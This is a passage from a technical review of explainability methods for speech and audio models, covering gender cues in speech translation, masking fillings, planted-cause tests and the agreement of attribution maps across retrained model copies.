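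With difference maps, removing the top 2 per cent of cells cut coverage to below 20 per cent, because these maps mark what the model needs to produce the word at all. With relative maps, removing 20 per cent of the cells still left coverage above 30 per cent. Removing the top 5 per cent flipped over 70 per cent of the feminine words that were still covered. For masculine words, the flip rate levelled off at about 30 per cent.

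The researchers suggest that the model may default to the masculine. If it writes the masculine form unless it detects a feminine voice, no particular cue in the recording produces a masculine word, so hiding parts of the recording cannot make the word feminine. They did not test this explanation in the first paper.

If the model does default to the masculine, the result for feminine words is also weaker, because the model should switch to the masculine whenever it loses enough information about the voice, whichever cells the program hides. Hiding the same number of cells at random, or the same number of the loudest cells, would show how many feminine words switch anyway, but the paper reports neither control.

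The asymmetry also depends on the model. With Conformer models that translate into only one language, hiding 10 per cent of the cells flipped between 30 and 60 per cent of the covered words of either gender. These models are much less accurate on gender. When women spoke about themselves, the models produced the feminine in only 39 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 77 to 81 per cent for the main model.

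### The decoder's preference for the masculine

In a follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, the same group (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) partly tested the masculine default. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had no information about the recording and had to rely on the earlier words of the translation and its training. For each gendered word, they divided the probability of the masculine form by the combined probability of the masculine and feminine forms.

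In the main model, the decoder alone gave the masculine form an average share of 0.81 in French, 0.76 in Spanish and 0.73 in Italian. In the training data, the masculine forms of the same words made up 0.68 to 0.71 on average, so the decoder leans towards the masculine even more than its training data do. For 119 of the 152 feminine words that the full model wrote in French, the decoder alone preferred the masculine, so the sound must have changed the outcome. For one translation of "become" into Italian, the decoder alone gave the masculine "diventato" a share of 0.85, while the full model gave the feminine "diventata" 0.99.

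This supports the idea of a masculine default, but an encoder output of zeros is unlike anything the decoder received in training, so its biases may differ from those it has when part of the recording is missing. A closer test would check whether the masculine words that are hard to flip are the ones for which the decoder's own bias toward the masculine form is strongest.

The Conformer models depend more on their decoders than the main model does. Their decoders' preference for the masculine correlated with that of the full model at 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the main model. Conti and colleagues conclude that the Conformer models use the voice less effectively, which fits their poor accuracy on feminine words.

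### Pitch, formants and the word "I"

Earlier researchers had assumed that translation models infer the speaker's gender from pitch. To test this, Conti and colleagues computed relative maps and analysed which frequencies and words scored highest. They included only examples in which hiding between 1 and 20 per cent of the spectrogram's cells had changed the word's gender, which were 37 to 47 per cent of the total, depending on the language and model. They argue that the highlighted cells demonstrably affect the choice of gender in these examples. Because of this restriction, the results do not describe the majority of words, whose gender did not change. Deletion also shows only that the hidden cells matter together, and some may be irrelevant when up to a fifth of the spectrogram is hidden.

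The highest scores were in the range of the formants, not in the pitch range, which the researchers set at 80 to 350 Hz. For masculine words, scores peaked at about 500 to 900 Hz and 1,200 to 1,600 Hz, and for feminine words at about 800 to 1,100 Hz and 1,400 to 1,800 Hz. These peaks roughly match the first two formants of men and women. The researchers conclude that the model uses information from across the spectrum, especially these formants, and that pitch is not the main cue.

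They do not rule out pitch, and note that in 99.9 per cent of the flipped examples at least one hidden cell was in the pitch range. That figure is weak evidence that the model uses pitch, because the range takes up about ten of the 80 frequency bands and even 1 per cent of a five-second recording is about 400 cells. A stronger reason not to rule out pitch is that it also sets the spacing of the harmonics across the whole spectrum. The model's spectrogram is fine enough to separate the harmonics, so hiding cells around 800 Hz removes evidence about pitch as well as about the first formant. Researchers could test the effect of pitch alone by changing the pitch of a recording while keeping its formants fixed, and checking whether the gender in the translation changes.

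To find the word that mattered most to a translated word's gender, the researchers used forced alignment to locate each English word in the recording, then gave it the highest score within its stretch of time. Surprisingly, the main model's top word was often "I", or another word for the speaker such as "I'm", "my" or "myself", rather than the English equivalent of the gendered word, such as "curious" for "curiosa".

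| Top-scoring word refers to the speaker | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, flipped examples | 45.2% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Main model, all examples | 32.5% | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Conformer models, flipped examples | 18.3% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Conformer models, all examples | 14.3% | 12.1% | 20.1% |

Conti and colleagues propose that the model links the gendered word to "I" and infers the speaker's gender from how "I" sounds. Text translation models use "she" and "he" in a similar way. Although "I" has no gender in writing, the spoken word carries the speaker's voice.

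The finding is more convincing in one respect because the scoring favors long words, which have more cells than a short word like "I" and so a better chance of containing the highest score. On the other hand, "I" is a loud vowel with strong formants, and it is very common in sentences in which people describe themselves. The study does not estimate how often "I" would come first by chance. It would help to compare "I" and other words that refer to the speaker with similar-sounding words that do not, for instance "my" with "by".

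The researchers take the higher percentages in flipped examples as evidence that these words affect the choice. But the two groups also differ in gender. In French, the gender changed for 66.7 per cent of feminine words and 24.9 per cent of masculine ones, so about two thirds of the flipped words were feminine, compared with 43 per cent of all words. Part of the gap could exist simply because "I" comes first more often for feminine words, if it does. The Conformer models have no gap in the expected direction in Italian.

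The samples are also small. The follow-up uses 355 French words for the main model, while the first paper reports 975 for the same model and what appear to be the same selection rules. Neither paper explains the difference. The results may also not apply to newer systems. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that models which connect a speech encoder to a text translation system through a small adapter do not capture the speaker's gender and default to the masculine more often.

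### Homophones and recognition errors

An English speech recogniser rarely has to choose a grammatical gender, so these experiments do not show how well contrastive maps work for recognition. *The Unheard Alternative* proposes two uses that would apply there: explaining how a model chooses between homophones such as "plain" and "plane", and contrasting a model's errors with the correct output. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tried either with contrastive spectrogram maps.

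*Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) compared the spectrograms of 35 pairs of English homophones, such as "wait" and "weight", and found systematic differences between the members of a pair. A recogniser could therefore use the sound of the word itself to choose between them, but it could also rely on the words around it. *HearInContext* (2026), a set of tests for recognisers, isolates the influence of context by keeping the recording fixed and changing the preceding conversation. If the transcript changes from one word to the other, the context must have made the difference. Even then, a relative map of the recording would have a highest-scoring patch, so a study of homophones would need to apply the relative score to the earlier text as well.

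To explain a recognition error with a contrastive map, the user must choose a rival word. MuST-SHE lists the alternative for every gendered word, and a correct transcript supplies one when the recogniser writes "soup" for "soap". The transcript is less helpful when the recogniser turns one word into three, because the formula compares single words. Without a correct transcript, the user has to find a plausible rival. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines errors by text models, takes from the model's ten most probable tokens the highest-ranked one that would have led to a better answer. If none would, the researchers consult a stronger model and, as a last resort, choose a token by hand, so the explanation depends partly on their choice.

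For invented text there may be no rival word, since the correct output could be silence or a completely different sentence. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead studied such errors by bypassing individual encoder blocks in two recognisers. Bypassing the last block changed the transcript of nearly every recording, while bypassing a middle block had little effect. The altered recognisers produced garbled or repetitive text, and none of the 354 outputs the researchers judged was the fluent invention they wanted to explain.

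## Tests with a planted cause and with different replacement sounds

A masking method has to replace any sound it removes, even if only with silence, so the change in the output combines the effect of losing the original sound with the effect of the replacement. Suppose silencing the middle of the vowel lowers a recogniser's probability for "soap" from 0.9 to 0.5. Part of the drop may come from the missing formants and part from the gap, which may be unlike anything in the training data or may resemble the closure of a /p/. There is no direct way to separate the two effects, because removing the formants always means putting something in their place.

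Two studies tested masking, one by varying the sound that replaced the masked parts and the other by planting a known cause of the network's output in the recording. Both used networks that detect singing in short pieces of music, so their results concern audio classification, not speech transcription.

### Five fillings for one singing detector

Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, studied a convolutional network that takes 1.6 seconds of music as a mel-spectrogram and outputs the probability of singing in the central frame. They explained its predictions with SoundLIME, a version of LIME that divides the spectrogram into segments, in this case either ten stretches of time or ten frequency bands. Each explanation consists of the three segments with the largest weights. They compared five ways to fill masked segments: zero, the lowest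 value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the average value in the excerpt, and random noise.

They first checked how much the explanations varied by chance. With zero as the filling, they needed about 50,000 random masks before five repetitions usually gave almost the same three segments. (Ten segments allow only $2^{10} = 1,024$ different masks, so running each one once, with the appropriate weight, would have eliminated the sampling noise with about a fiftieth of the computation.) With 70,000 masks, every filling except the dataset minimum gave stable explanations.

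The choice of filling changed the explanations considerably. In seven of eight excerpts, no segment appeared in the top three under all five fillings. That criterion is strict, but a comparison on 1,800 excerpts also showed that the explanations depended on the filling. Explanations with the average value were closest to those with zero, while explanations with noise quite often shared no segment with them.

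The similarity between zero and the average may come from normalisation. Mishra and colleagues list zero among the near-silent fillings, but the detector takes a normalised spectrogram. If they wrote the zeros after normalisation, zero stood for the average energy of each band in the training data. They themselves warn that zero can make quiet parts of such a spectrogram louder. "Zero" therefore describes different sounds in different studies. Zeros in a waveform are silence, while the zeros that SPES writes are the mean energy of the utterance.

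To find the best filling, the researchers made excerpts in which they knew where the singing was. They took songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks, cut each instrumental excerpt into ten time segments and replaced three of them with the vocals. The detector correctly found singing in 656 of these excerpts. The table shows how often SoundLIME's top three segments were the ones with vocals. The last row gives the rates for a random choice of three segments.

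| Filling | All three correct (%) | At least two correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34 | 84 |
| Zero | 24 | 81 |
| Noise | 18 | 80 |
| Minimum of the excerpt | 7 | 63 |
| Random choice | 0.8 | 18 |

All four fillings do much better than chance, and the average does best. Mishra and colleagues attribute the low rates of complete matches partly to the artificial excerpts, in which voices are unaccompanied, unlike in the training songs.

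Another reason may be that the test treats every segment with vocals as a cause. The network classifies only the central frame, so singing in a segment at the edge of the excerpt may hardly affect its output. The test would then count a faithful explanation as partly wrong for leaving that segment out.

The remedy they propose has the same weakness. Users would use their knowledge of the task to shortlist suitable fillings, then choose the one whose explanations best match human annotations, which selects for plausibility. If a recogniser relied on something odd, such as a click before a word, the procedure would favour fillings that hide that reliance.

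### Running a classifier on the filling alone

Replacing a whole recording with a filling directly tests whether the filling is neutral. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, did this with 1,100 clips and three classifiers that score 527 kinds of sound. When the filling was zeros, which mean silence here, two classifiers scored "Silence" highest and the third scored "Music" highest. When it was the average energy of each frequency, one classifier ranked "Mains hum" first for 857 of the clips. When it was noise, the most common labels were "White noise" and "Static".

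García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that no filling was neutral. Their standard for neutrality, a probability of 0.5 for every class, is odd, because a classifier without information should give low probabilities to 527 mostly rare sounds. The classifier's answers for silence and noise are also largely correct. But this is a problem for masking, because the classifier treats the filling as a sound like any other, and its output for a half-masked clip depends on both the filling and what remains of the original.

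The researchers also measured this competition. They treated a classifier's scores (as logits, a transformation of its probabilities) as a point with 527 coordinates and drew a line from the completely filled clip to the original. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the vector along that line and $\Delta\mathbf{v}$ the distance and direction from the filled clip to a partly masked one. Then

$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = \tau\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{v}_\perp, \qquad \tau = \frac{\Delta\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2},$$

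where $\mathbf{v}_\perp$ is the part at right angles to the line. The length of this sideways part was 41 to 77 per cent of the length of $\Delta\mathbf{v}$, depending on the classifier and the filling. LIME and similar methods follow the score of a single class, so they do not register most of this movement.

Not all of the sideways movement comes from the filling, however. Suppose a clip contains a dog and rain, and restoring both sounds raises their two scores by 4 each, so $\mathbf{d} = (4, 4)$. A mask that hides only the dog leaves an ideal classifier at $(0, 4)$. The sideways part is then $(-2, 2)$, which is 71 per cent of the length of $(0, 4)$, although the classifier has responded as it should. The sideways movement often had a similar main direction however much of the clip the masks hid, which is stronger evidence that the filling has an effect. In one classifier with zeros as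 the filling, a single direction accounted for 32 per cent of the variance in sideways movement over all clips.

### Planting a known cause

A deletion test can't show which replacement sound is best, because it favours methods that use the same replacement sound as the test. García-Peguinho and colleagues call such comparisons circular and avoid them. Planting a cause avoids this problem, because the researchers know beforehand what changed the output.

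Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, altered music excerpts so that a singing detector gave the opposite answer, aiming for changes that a listener would not notice. Nothing else differed between the original and altered excerpts, so the alteration must have caused the changed answer, and its position in the spectrogram is known. The researchers divided each spectrogram into 20 segments, five in time by four in frequency, and tested whether LIME would identify the segments responsible for the changed answer.

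LIME did find large, clearly visible alterations. For the subtle ones, Praher and colleagues added only the parts of the alteration in LIME's top three segments to the original excerpt. This reversed the detector's answer in 21 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of alteration and on whether the detector had first found singing. Choosing segments by the strength of the alteration worked better for almost any number of segments. With every segment that had a positive LIME weight, the answer changed in 44 to 91 per cent of cases, compared with 55 to 99 per cent for the same number of segments chosen by strength.

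The clearest test used excerpts in which altering a single segment was enough. LIME ranked that segment first in fewer than half of them, far better than the 5 per cent expected by chance, but a user has no way to tell whether a given explanation is correct. The usual measure of how well LIME's linear formula fits was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones.

LIME's mask sampling may explain many of the misses. If each mask hides every segment with a probability of 0.5, as is common, only about 11 of the 8,192 masks per excerpt hide three segments or fewer. A subtle alteration that changes the detector's output for the intact excerpt may have no effect when half the music is hidden. LIME's explanation could then be accurate for half-masked music but still miss the cause of the original output. Hiding one segment at a time would take only 20 runs and leave most of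 the excerpt intact, but the study does not include this comparison.

Praher and colleagues also did not test gradient methods. They chose LIME because it had outperformed other methods in a similar test on images. The results are evidence against trusting a single LIME explanation, but they do not show that gradients would have done better.

Praher and colleagues also tried zero, the minimum and the average as fillings and found similar results. This seems to contradict the earlier study, but fillings with similar hit rates can still produce different explanations. In Mishra and colleagues' own test, explanations made with three different fillings included at least two of the correct segments about equally often, although the choice of filling could change an individual explanation completely.

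These subtle alterations also differ from the causes of ordinary recognition errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an alternative that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. They add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that gives away the class, and confirm that the trained model uses it. They then check whether the attribution map ranks the shortcut near the top. The equivalent for speech would be a short beep in every training recording that contains "soap". If the beep alone later made the recogniser output "soap", a faithful map would have to highlight the beep, even if that looked implausible.

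*TRACE* (2026) uses a weaker kind of ground truth to test models that answer questions about sound, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. The recordings are artificial mixtures, so the time of each event is known. The researchers set small windows of the waveform to zero, compute Shapley values and measure the share of total attribution that falls on the relevant event. A low share could mean that the attribution map is wrong or that the model guessed without using the event. The share may also depend on the choice of silence as the replacement sound.

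### How speech recognisers respond to gaps

A recogniser may restore a missing sound, as people do. *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme'* (2019) describes Richard Warren's experiments, in which a cough replaced a short piece of speech and listeners did not notice the gap. According to *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), Gessinger and colleagues found a similar effect in both recognisers when silence or noise replaced part of the speech.

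The probing study looked at natural gaps, where speakers drop the last consonant of words ending in /nt/ or /nd/. The researchers trained a small classifier on the recognisers' internal representation of the remaining /n/. In fully pronounced words, it distinguished /nt/ from /nd/ with about 94 per cent accuracy for wav2vec 2.0 and 95 per cent for Whisper. The representation of the /n/ therefore contains information about the consonant that should follow. However, the data contain up to 100 examples of the same word, so the classifier may have identified whole words rather than the missing consonant.

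Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking*, silenced one consonant at a time in isolated words and checked whether three recognisers still transcribed the word correctly. The recognisers were Whisper, the CTC model MMS and Qwen3-ASR, which includes a large language model. The researchers kept only words that each recogniser had transcribed correctly before the masking, and extended each silence by a quarter of the neighbouring sounds to remove traces of the consonant.

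Yeo and colleagues found that silencing a common consonant did less damage than silencing a rare one when they controlled for the number of word pairs that the consonant distinguishes. The rank correlation between frequency and damage, averaged over the recognisers, ranged from −0.42 to −0.78 across the five datasets. They suggest that common consonants are easier to predict from the rest of the word. The correlations were similar for MMS, which has no autoregressive decoder, so an encoder alone may compensate for a missing sound. A low masking score can therefore mean that the recogniser normally uses a sound but can do without it.

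They used only silence as the replacement, which makes it hard to compare different types of consonant. Silencing a /p/ removes the burst but leaves the closure much as it was. When an /s/ in the middle of a word is silenced, the noise is replaced by something like a closure. An /s/ could therefore seem more important than a /p/ because silence is a misleading substitute for it.

Recognisers can also invent text in response to a replacement sound. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 clips without speech, and it produced words for 40.3 per cent of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about a third of the invented transcripts. The researchers also added silence before the speech, after it, or both in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected invented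 or repeated text in 17.1 per cent of the results.

This is unlikely to affect short masks much. With other non-speech sounds as padding, the rate was 0.3 per cent for one-second additions and 44.5 per cent for 30-second ones. The risk is greater when very little speech remains, as in the late steps of a deletion test or in Wu and colleagues' procedure, which starts from complete silence and restores frames. SPES limits the problem when it computes its maps by supplying the original earlier tokens, so that invented text cannot build up.

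### Making the gap less unusual

The most common reply to these objections is to use a filling that appeared in the model's training. Fucci and colleagues defend SPES's zeros this way, since SpecAugment writes zeros into the training spectrograms. García-Peguinho and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of the same classifier, one trained with SpecAugment and one without. With zeros as the filling, SpecAugment roughly halved the variation in the sideways movement within a clip, from 14.6 to 7.5, but it made little difference with the other two fillings. At least in this classifier, training with a filling helps with that filling but does not make the model robust to gaps in general.

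Using a replacement sound that is familiar from training also has a drawback. A recogniser trained with SpecAugment has to produce the full transcript although part of the sound is missing, so it learns to fill gaps from context. *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) goes further, replacing whole words with silence or white noise in both training and test recordings. A silent gap also signals that a word is missing. If a masking method used the same replacement, an important word might score low because the recogniser had learned to predict it from context.

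A gap in the audio removes information even when the recogniser has been trained on such gaps. *AnomaSense* (2026) trained and tested a recogniser on recordings with part of each second set to zero. Zeroing scattered waveform samples had little effect on the word error rate until about 80 per cent of them were gone. One continuous gap covering half of each second raised the error rate to nearly 70 per cent. Because the recogniser had seen masked speech in training, most of this difference probably reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar input. The experiment had only four speakers.

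Noise avoids the false closure that silence creates, but it can resemble a fricative, and Warren's cough experiment suggests that it may encourage a listener to restore the missing sound. In the test with planted vocals, replacing sounds with noise was also less accurate than replacing them with the average value.

Other researchers have tried to make the altered input resemble a real recording. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) describes experiments on detectors of artificial speech that mask an internal representation of the sound. The researchers replaced pauses mostly with the average pause from genuine recordings, and loud speech sounds with the average of their unmasked neighbours. The second method avoids an abrupt edge, but it may restore much of what the mask removed if the neighbours belong to the same vowel.

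*audioLIME* (2020), a method for music, separates a recording into its sources and removes whole sources instead of rectangles. If the separation was good enough, this could show whether a background voice caused a speech recognition error, but not which part of a word mattered.

Averaging over several fillings would reduce the influence of any single one, but it can hide informative differences between them. Suppose the closure of a /p/ scores 0 with silence, 0.3 with average energy and 0.6 with noise, while part of a vowel scores 0.3 with all three. Both average 0.3. The separate scores suggest that the recogniser relies on the absence of sound in the closure, since only fillings that add sound have an effect. Publishing the score for each filling would preserve this information.

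Integrated gradients have the same problem, because their reference input plays the same role as the replacement sound in masking. With silence as the reference, a completely silent closure scores exactly zero, just as it does when a masking method replaces it with silence.

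## Agreement of maps across retrained copies of a model

Shen and colleagues tested attribution methods without needing to know which parts of a recording a network had used. They trained the same classifier nine times and checked whether each method produced similar maps for all nine copies. They compared, on the same speech models, gradient methods (gradient saliency and integrated gradients) with perturbation methods (LIME and feature ablation, which hides one unit at a time).

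### Nine copies of one classifier

All the copies started from wav2vec2-base, a network that had already learned general features of speech. The researchers added new output layers and trained each copy further on labelled recordings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. This generator typically sets the first weights of the new layers and the order of the training recordings. The nine copies form 36 pairs.

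One set of copies identified the speaker's gender and another identified the speaker, using 12,040 Common Voice recordings of 40 people. A third set identified the intent of spoken commands like "Turn up the bedroom heat", where the intent consists of an action, an object and a location. Shen and colleagues expected identifying intent to depend on particular words, and the other two tasks to depend on lower-level features of the sound.

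They computed maps for three kinds of input: the waveform, a spectrogram and the network's internal embedding, a list of numbers that its first layers compute every 20 milliseconds. They kept these layers fixed during training, so every copy had the same embedding for a given recording. On the waveform, the gradient methods scored every sample, while the perturbation methods hid spans of 10 milliseconds because shorter spans would have taken too much computation. They used silence as the replacement value and as the reference for integrated gradients.

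### A spectrogram map for a waveform model

A network that reads waveforms has a derivative for each sample but none for each frequency. Shen and colleagues solved this with a step from Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*. A Fourier transform gives each time-frequency cell a magnitude, which the spectrogram shows, and a phase, which is the position of the wave in its cycle. The program stores the phases and puts the inverse transform in front of the network. The two together form a model that takes the magnitudes $\mathbf{A}$ as input:

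$$S(\mathbf{A}) = g\bigl(\text{ISTFT}(\mathbf{A} \odot e^{i\boldsymbol{\theta}})\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{t,f}} = \sum_n \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_n} \, \frac{\partial x_n}{\partial A_{t,f}},$$

where $g$ is the network's score for a waveform, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ holds the original phases, ISTFT is the inverse short-time Fourier transform and $x_n$ is the $n$-th waveform sample. If the magnitudes are unchanged, the inverse transform restores the original waveform and the network gives its usual output.

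The last factor, $\partial x_n / \partial A_{t,f}$, traces a short tone at frequency $f$ in frame $t$. The derivative therefore measures how much the score would change if that tone became slightly louder, and computing it requires no retraining. Masking is inexact because spectrogram frames usually overlap. When one cell is set to zero, the neighbouring frames still supply some sound at that frequency and moment.

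Mancini and colleagues applied six gradient methods to a network that detects Parkinson's disease. The methods had similar faithfulness scores, but in the paper's example, three of them highlighted different parts of the same spectrogram. Shen and colleagues ask whether a single method produces similar maps across retrained copies of a model.

### Overlap of the top fifth

Their measure, inter-seed agreement, uses only the highest-scoring 20 per cent of each map. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of top-scoring units for the same recording in copies $i$ and $j$, the agreement is

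$$\frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i|},$$

averaged over all recordings. Take two random maps with 100 cells each. Each of the 20 top cells in the first has a 20 per cent chance of being among the top 20 in the second, so on average 4 cells match, and 4 / 20 = 0.2. Shen and colleagues measured this chance level by shuffling the scores in each map.

A fixed share of 20 per cent also limits how high the agreement can go. Suppose that two maps always rank the cells that matter above the others, but that noise determines the order within each group. The expected agreement then depends on how many cells matter:

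| Cells that matter, out of 100 | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

If 5 cells are important, both maps include all of them and fill their other 15 places at random, which adds about 2.4 chance matches. If 60 are important, each map contains a different set of 20 equally good cells. A voice that reveals the speaker's gender throughout a recording is closer to the second case. Two correct maps could therefore have an agreement of 0.35.

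### Fine maps and whole words

At the finest resolution, agreement was mostly below 0.6, except for integrated gradients for gender on the embedding, which had a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread between pairs. The 36 pairs are not independent, since a single unusual copy would affect eight of them. Integrated gradients were generally the most consistent method, although their agreement stayed below 0.5 on most tasks. Agreement for LIME was often barely above chance. The choice of method affected agreement more than the choice of input.

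Integrated gradients may lead partly because its formula includes the distance between the input and the reference, which is the same in all nine copies. Suppose the average derivatives all had the same size but random signs, drawn independently in each copy. The top fifth of each map would then be the units with positive scores among the 40 per cent furthest from the reference, which are the loudest samples if the input is a waveform and the reference is silence. Each unit in one copy's top fifth would have a one-in-two chance of being in another's, for an agreement of 0.5. Real derivatives also vary in size, which would lower this figure, but the shuffled baseline of 0.2 does not account for the effect at all. Shuffling only the derivatives and then multiplying by the input would give a fairer baseline.

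LIME chooses its masks at random, so two LIME maps of the same copy can differ. The paper does not report how many masks each map used. Mishra and colleagues needed about 50,000 random masks to get stable explanations with only ten segments, and a three-second recording has 300 spans of 10 milliseconds. On average, maps of two different copies cannot agree more than two maps of the same copy, so running LIME twice on one copy would show how much of the disagreement comes from the masks.

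Summing the fine-grained scores over frames or words did not improve agreement. Even for intent, agreement on the embedding stayed below 0.6, though Shen and colleagues had expected the sums to smooth out small variations. They kept the signs of the scores, so positive and negative values could cancel. For plain gradients, the sum over one frame of the embedding is the effect of raising all its numbers by the same small amount, and there is no reason to expect a change in the sound to do that.

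Research on text suggests that this choice matters. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) also had to reduce many numbers per word to one score. They used either the mean or the L2 norm, which squares the numbers before adding them so that positive and negative values can't cancel. For gradient times input on one transformer, the average over their quality measures was 0.36 with the mean and 0.80 with the norm, compared with 0.20 for random scores. Shen and colleagues did not try a sum without signs.

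Hiding whole words improved agreement only for intent, and less for the location than for the action and the object. Results also differed less between the three kinds of input than at fine resolution. Shen and colleagues explain that a command's meaning depends on specific words, so the copies' maps can't differ much. They suggest that the other words may contain more redundant cues to the location. For gender and speaker, they found no consistently reliable combination of method and input.

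Hiding a whole word can rank words more consistently across copies than adding up the effects of hiding its parts. In an invented example, a word lasts 400 milliseconds, or 40 spans. Hiding one span lowers the probability of the intent by only 0.001 on average, because the neighbouring spans carry nearly the same information, and this effect varies randomly by about 0.005 between copies. The sum over the word is 0.04, give or take 0.03, so another word can easily come first in some copies. Hiding all 40 spans at once might lower the probability by 0.9, and variation of this size would then no longer affect the ranking.

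Using words as the unit also makes the measure coarser. In a five-word command, the top fifth is a single word, so the maps from two copies agree either completely or not at all. An average of 0.8 would mean that the top word was the same in 80 per cent of such commands. *More Than Words* (2021) found a similar effect of unit size in text classifiers, where maps of whole sentences usually agreed more across copies than maps of single tokens.

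### Whether equally accurate copies use the same cues

Low agreement counts against a method only if the copies use the same cues. Shen and colleagues assume they do, because all the copies started from the same network and perform almost identically. The table shows the copies' accuracy and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between their answers and is 0 at chance and 1 when all the answers match. The last column covers only recordings that at least one copy got wrong.

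| Task | Accuracy (%) | Kappa, all recordings | Kappa, recordings with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.9 | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 99.0 | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Intent: action | 99.7 | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Intent: object | 99.9 | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Intent: location | 99.9 | 0.999 | 0.591 |

The overall kappa adds little information beyond the accuracy, because copies that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. The last column is more informative about differences between copies, and it shows only moderate agreement. For gender, that column is based on very few recordings, because an accuracy of 99.9 per cent on about 2,400 test recordings means two or three errors per copy.

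Two copies of a model can also give the same answers while using entirely different cues. Suppose one copy identifies gender from pitch and another from the formants. In most recordings both cues indicate the same gender, so both copies are right, but faithful maps of the two would highlight different frequencies. Because speech is so redundant, the low agreement between maps could reflect real differences between the models.

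For three of the four methods, the disagreement must reflect a real difference between the copies. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and feature ablation involve no random choices once a network is trained, and they depend only on how its output responds to its input. If two copies gave the same output for every possible input, their maps would be identical, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Where the maps differ, the copies must respond differently to altered versions of the recording, even if they agree on the original. It is unclear whether these differences affect what the copies rely on or are small irregularities in the response that never change an answer. Shen and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which the effects of single fine units are very small and noisy.

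The published version of their paper cites Atanasova and colleagues in support of the assumption, but those researchers caution that similar predictions do not guarantee similar reasons. They therefore also compared the copies' internal activations, and expected similar maps only where the activations were similar. The same check would have been fairly easy for the nine speech classifiers, since copies that start from the same weights probably still have corresponding units.

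More recent evidence from a speech recogniser also weakens the assumption. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained parts of a recogniser with six seeds on 460 hours of read audiobooks. All the trained parts started from the same weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Although the six copies' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobook recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, where the copy that did best on the audiobooks did worst.

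Ginjala and colleagues did not compute attribution maps, so these copies may still have used the same cues and differed only in how well they handled noise or unfamiliar accents. Shen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on recordings similar to the training data, where such differences would not show. Their seeds probably had more influence because they could also change the starting weights of the output layers.

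*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) examines classifiers that detect impaired speech in a clinical dataset, and shows that different cues can each be enough to predict the same label. After the researchers equalised the loudness of the recordings, a classifier that received only silent segments still reached an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The most important features differed substantially between classifiers trained on full recordings, on their first second and on the silences. Because these classifiers received different inputs, the result shows that alternative cues exist, but not that copies trained on the same input would rely on different ones.

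Swapping maps between copies would test this directly, but Shen and colleagues did not do so. The test would remove the fifth of a recording that scores highest on one copy's map and run both copies on the result, then repeat this with the other copy's map. If each copy lost more accuracy with its own map than with the other's, the differences between the maps would reflect different cues. If both maps lowered accuracy equally, the differences would hardly matter to the classifiers' decisions.

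### Agreement without accuracy

High agreement can also be misleading. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared a trained text classifier's maps with those from a second trained copy and from an untrained one. They took the top quarter of the words or word pieces in each map and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. Agreement by chance would be about 14 per cent. SmoothGrad, in the table, averages the gradient over noisy versions of the input.

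| Method | Overlap with a second trained copy (%) | Overlap with an untrained copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

For the three gradient methods, the overlap was nearly as high with a classifier that had not learned the task. This untrained copy kept the language network and had random weights only in its last layers, which may explain much of the overlap. SHAP, which hides words and uses only the model's output, clearly distinguished the two cases. Zafar and colleagues also suggest redundancy as a possible reason trained copies disagree, since several words in a film review can each reveal the same opinion.

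The nine speech classifiers shared fixed first layers and a common starting point, which could explain some of the agreement between their maps. A tenth copy with random output layers would have shown how much. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten copies of the language model BERT and concluded that its own method, ALTI, is more robust than gradient methods because its maps agree more. Without an untrained copy or a test of faithfulness, that comparison also cannot rule out that some of the agreement comes from what the copies share.

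### What a test on recognisers would need

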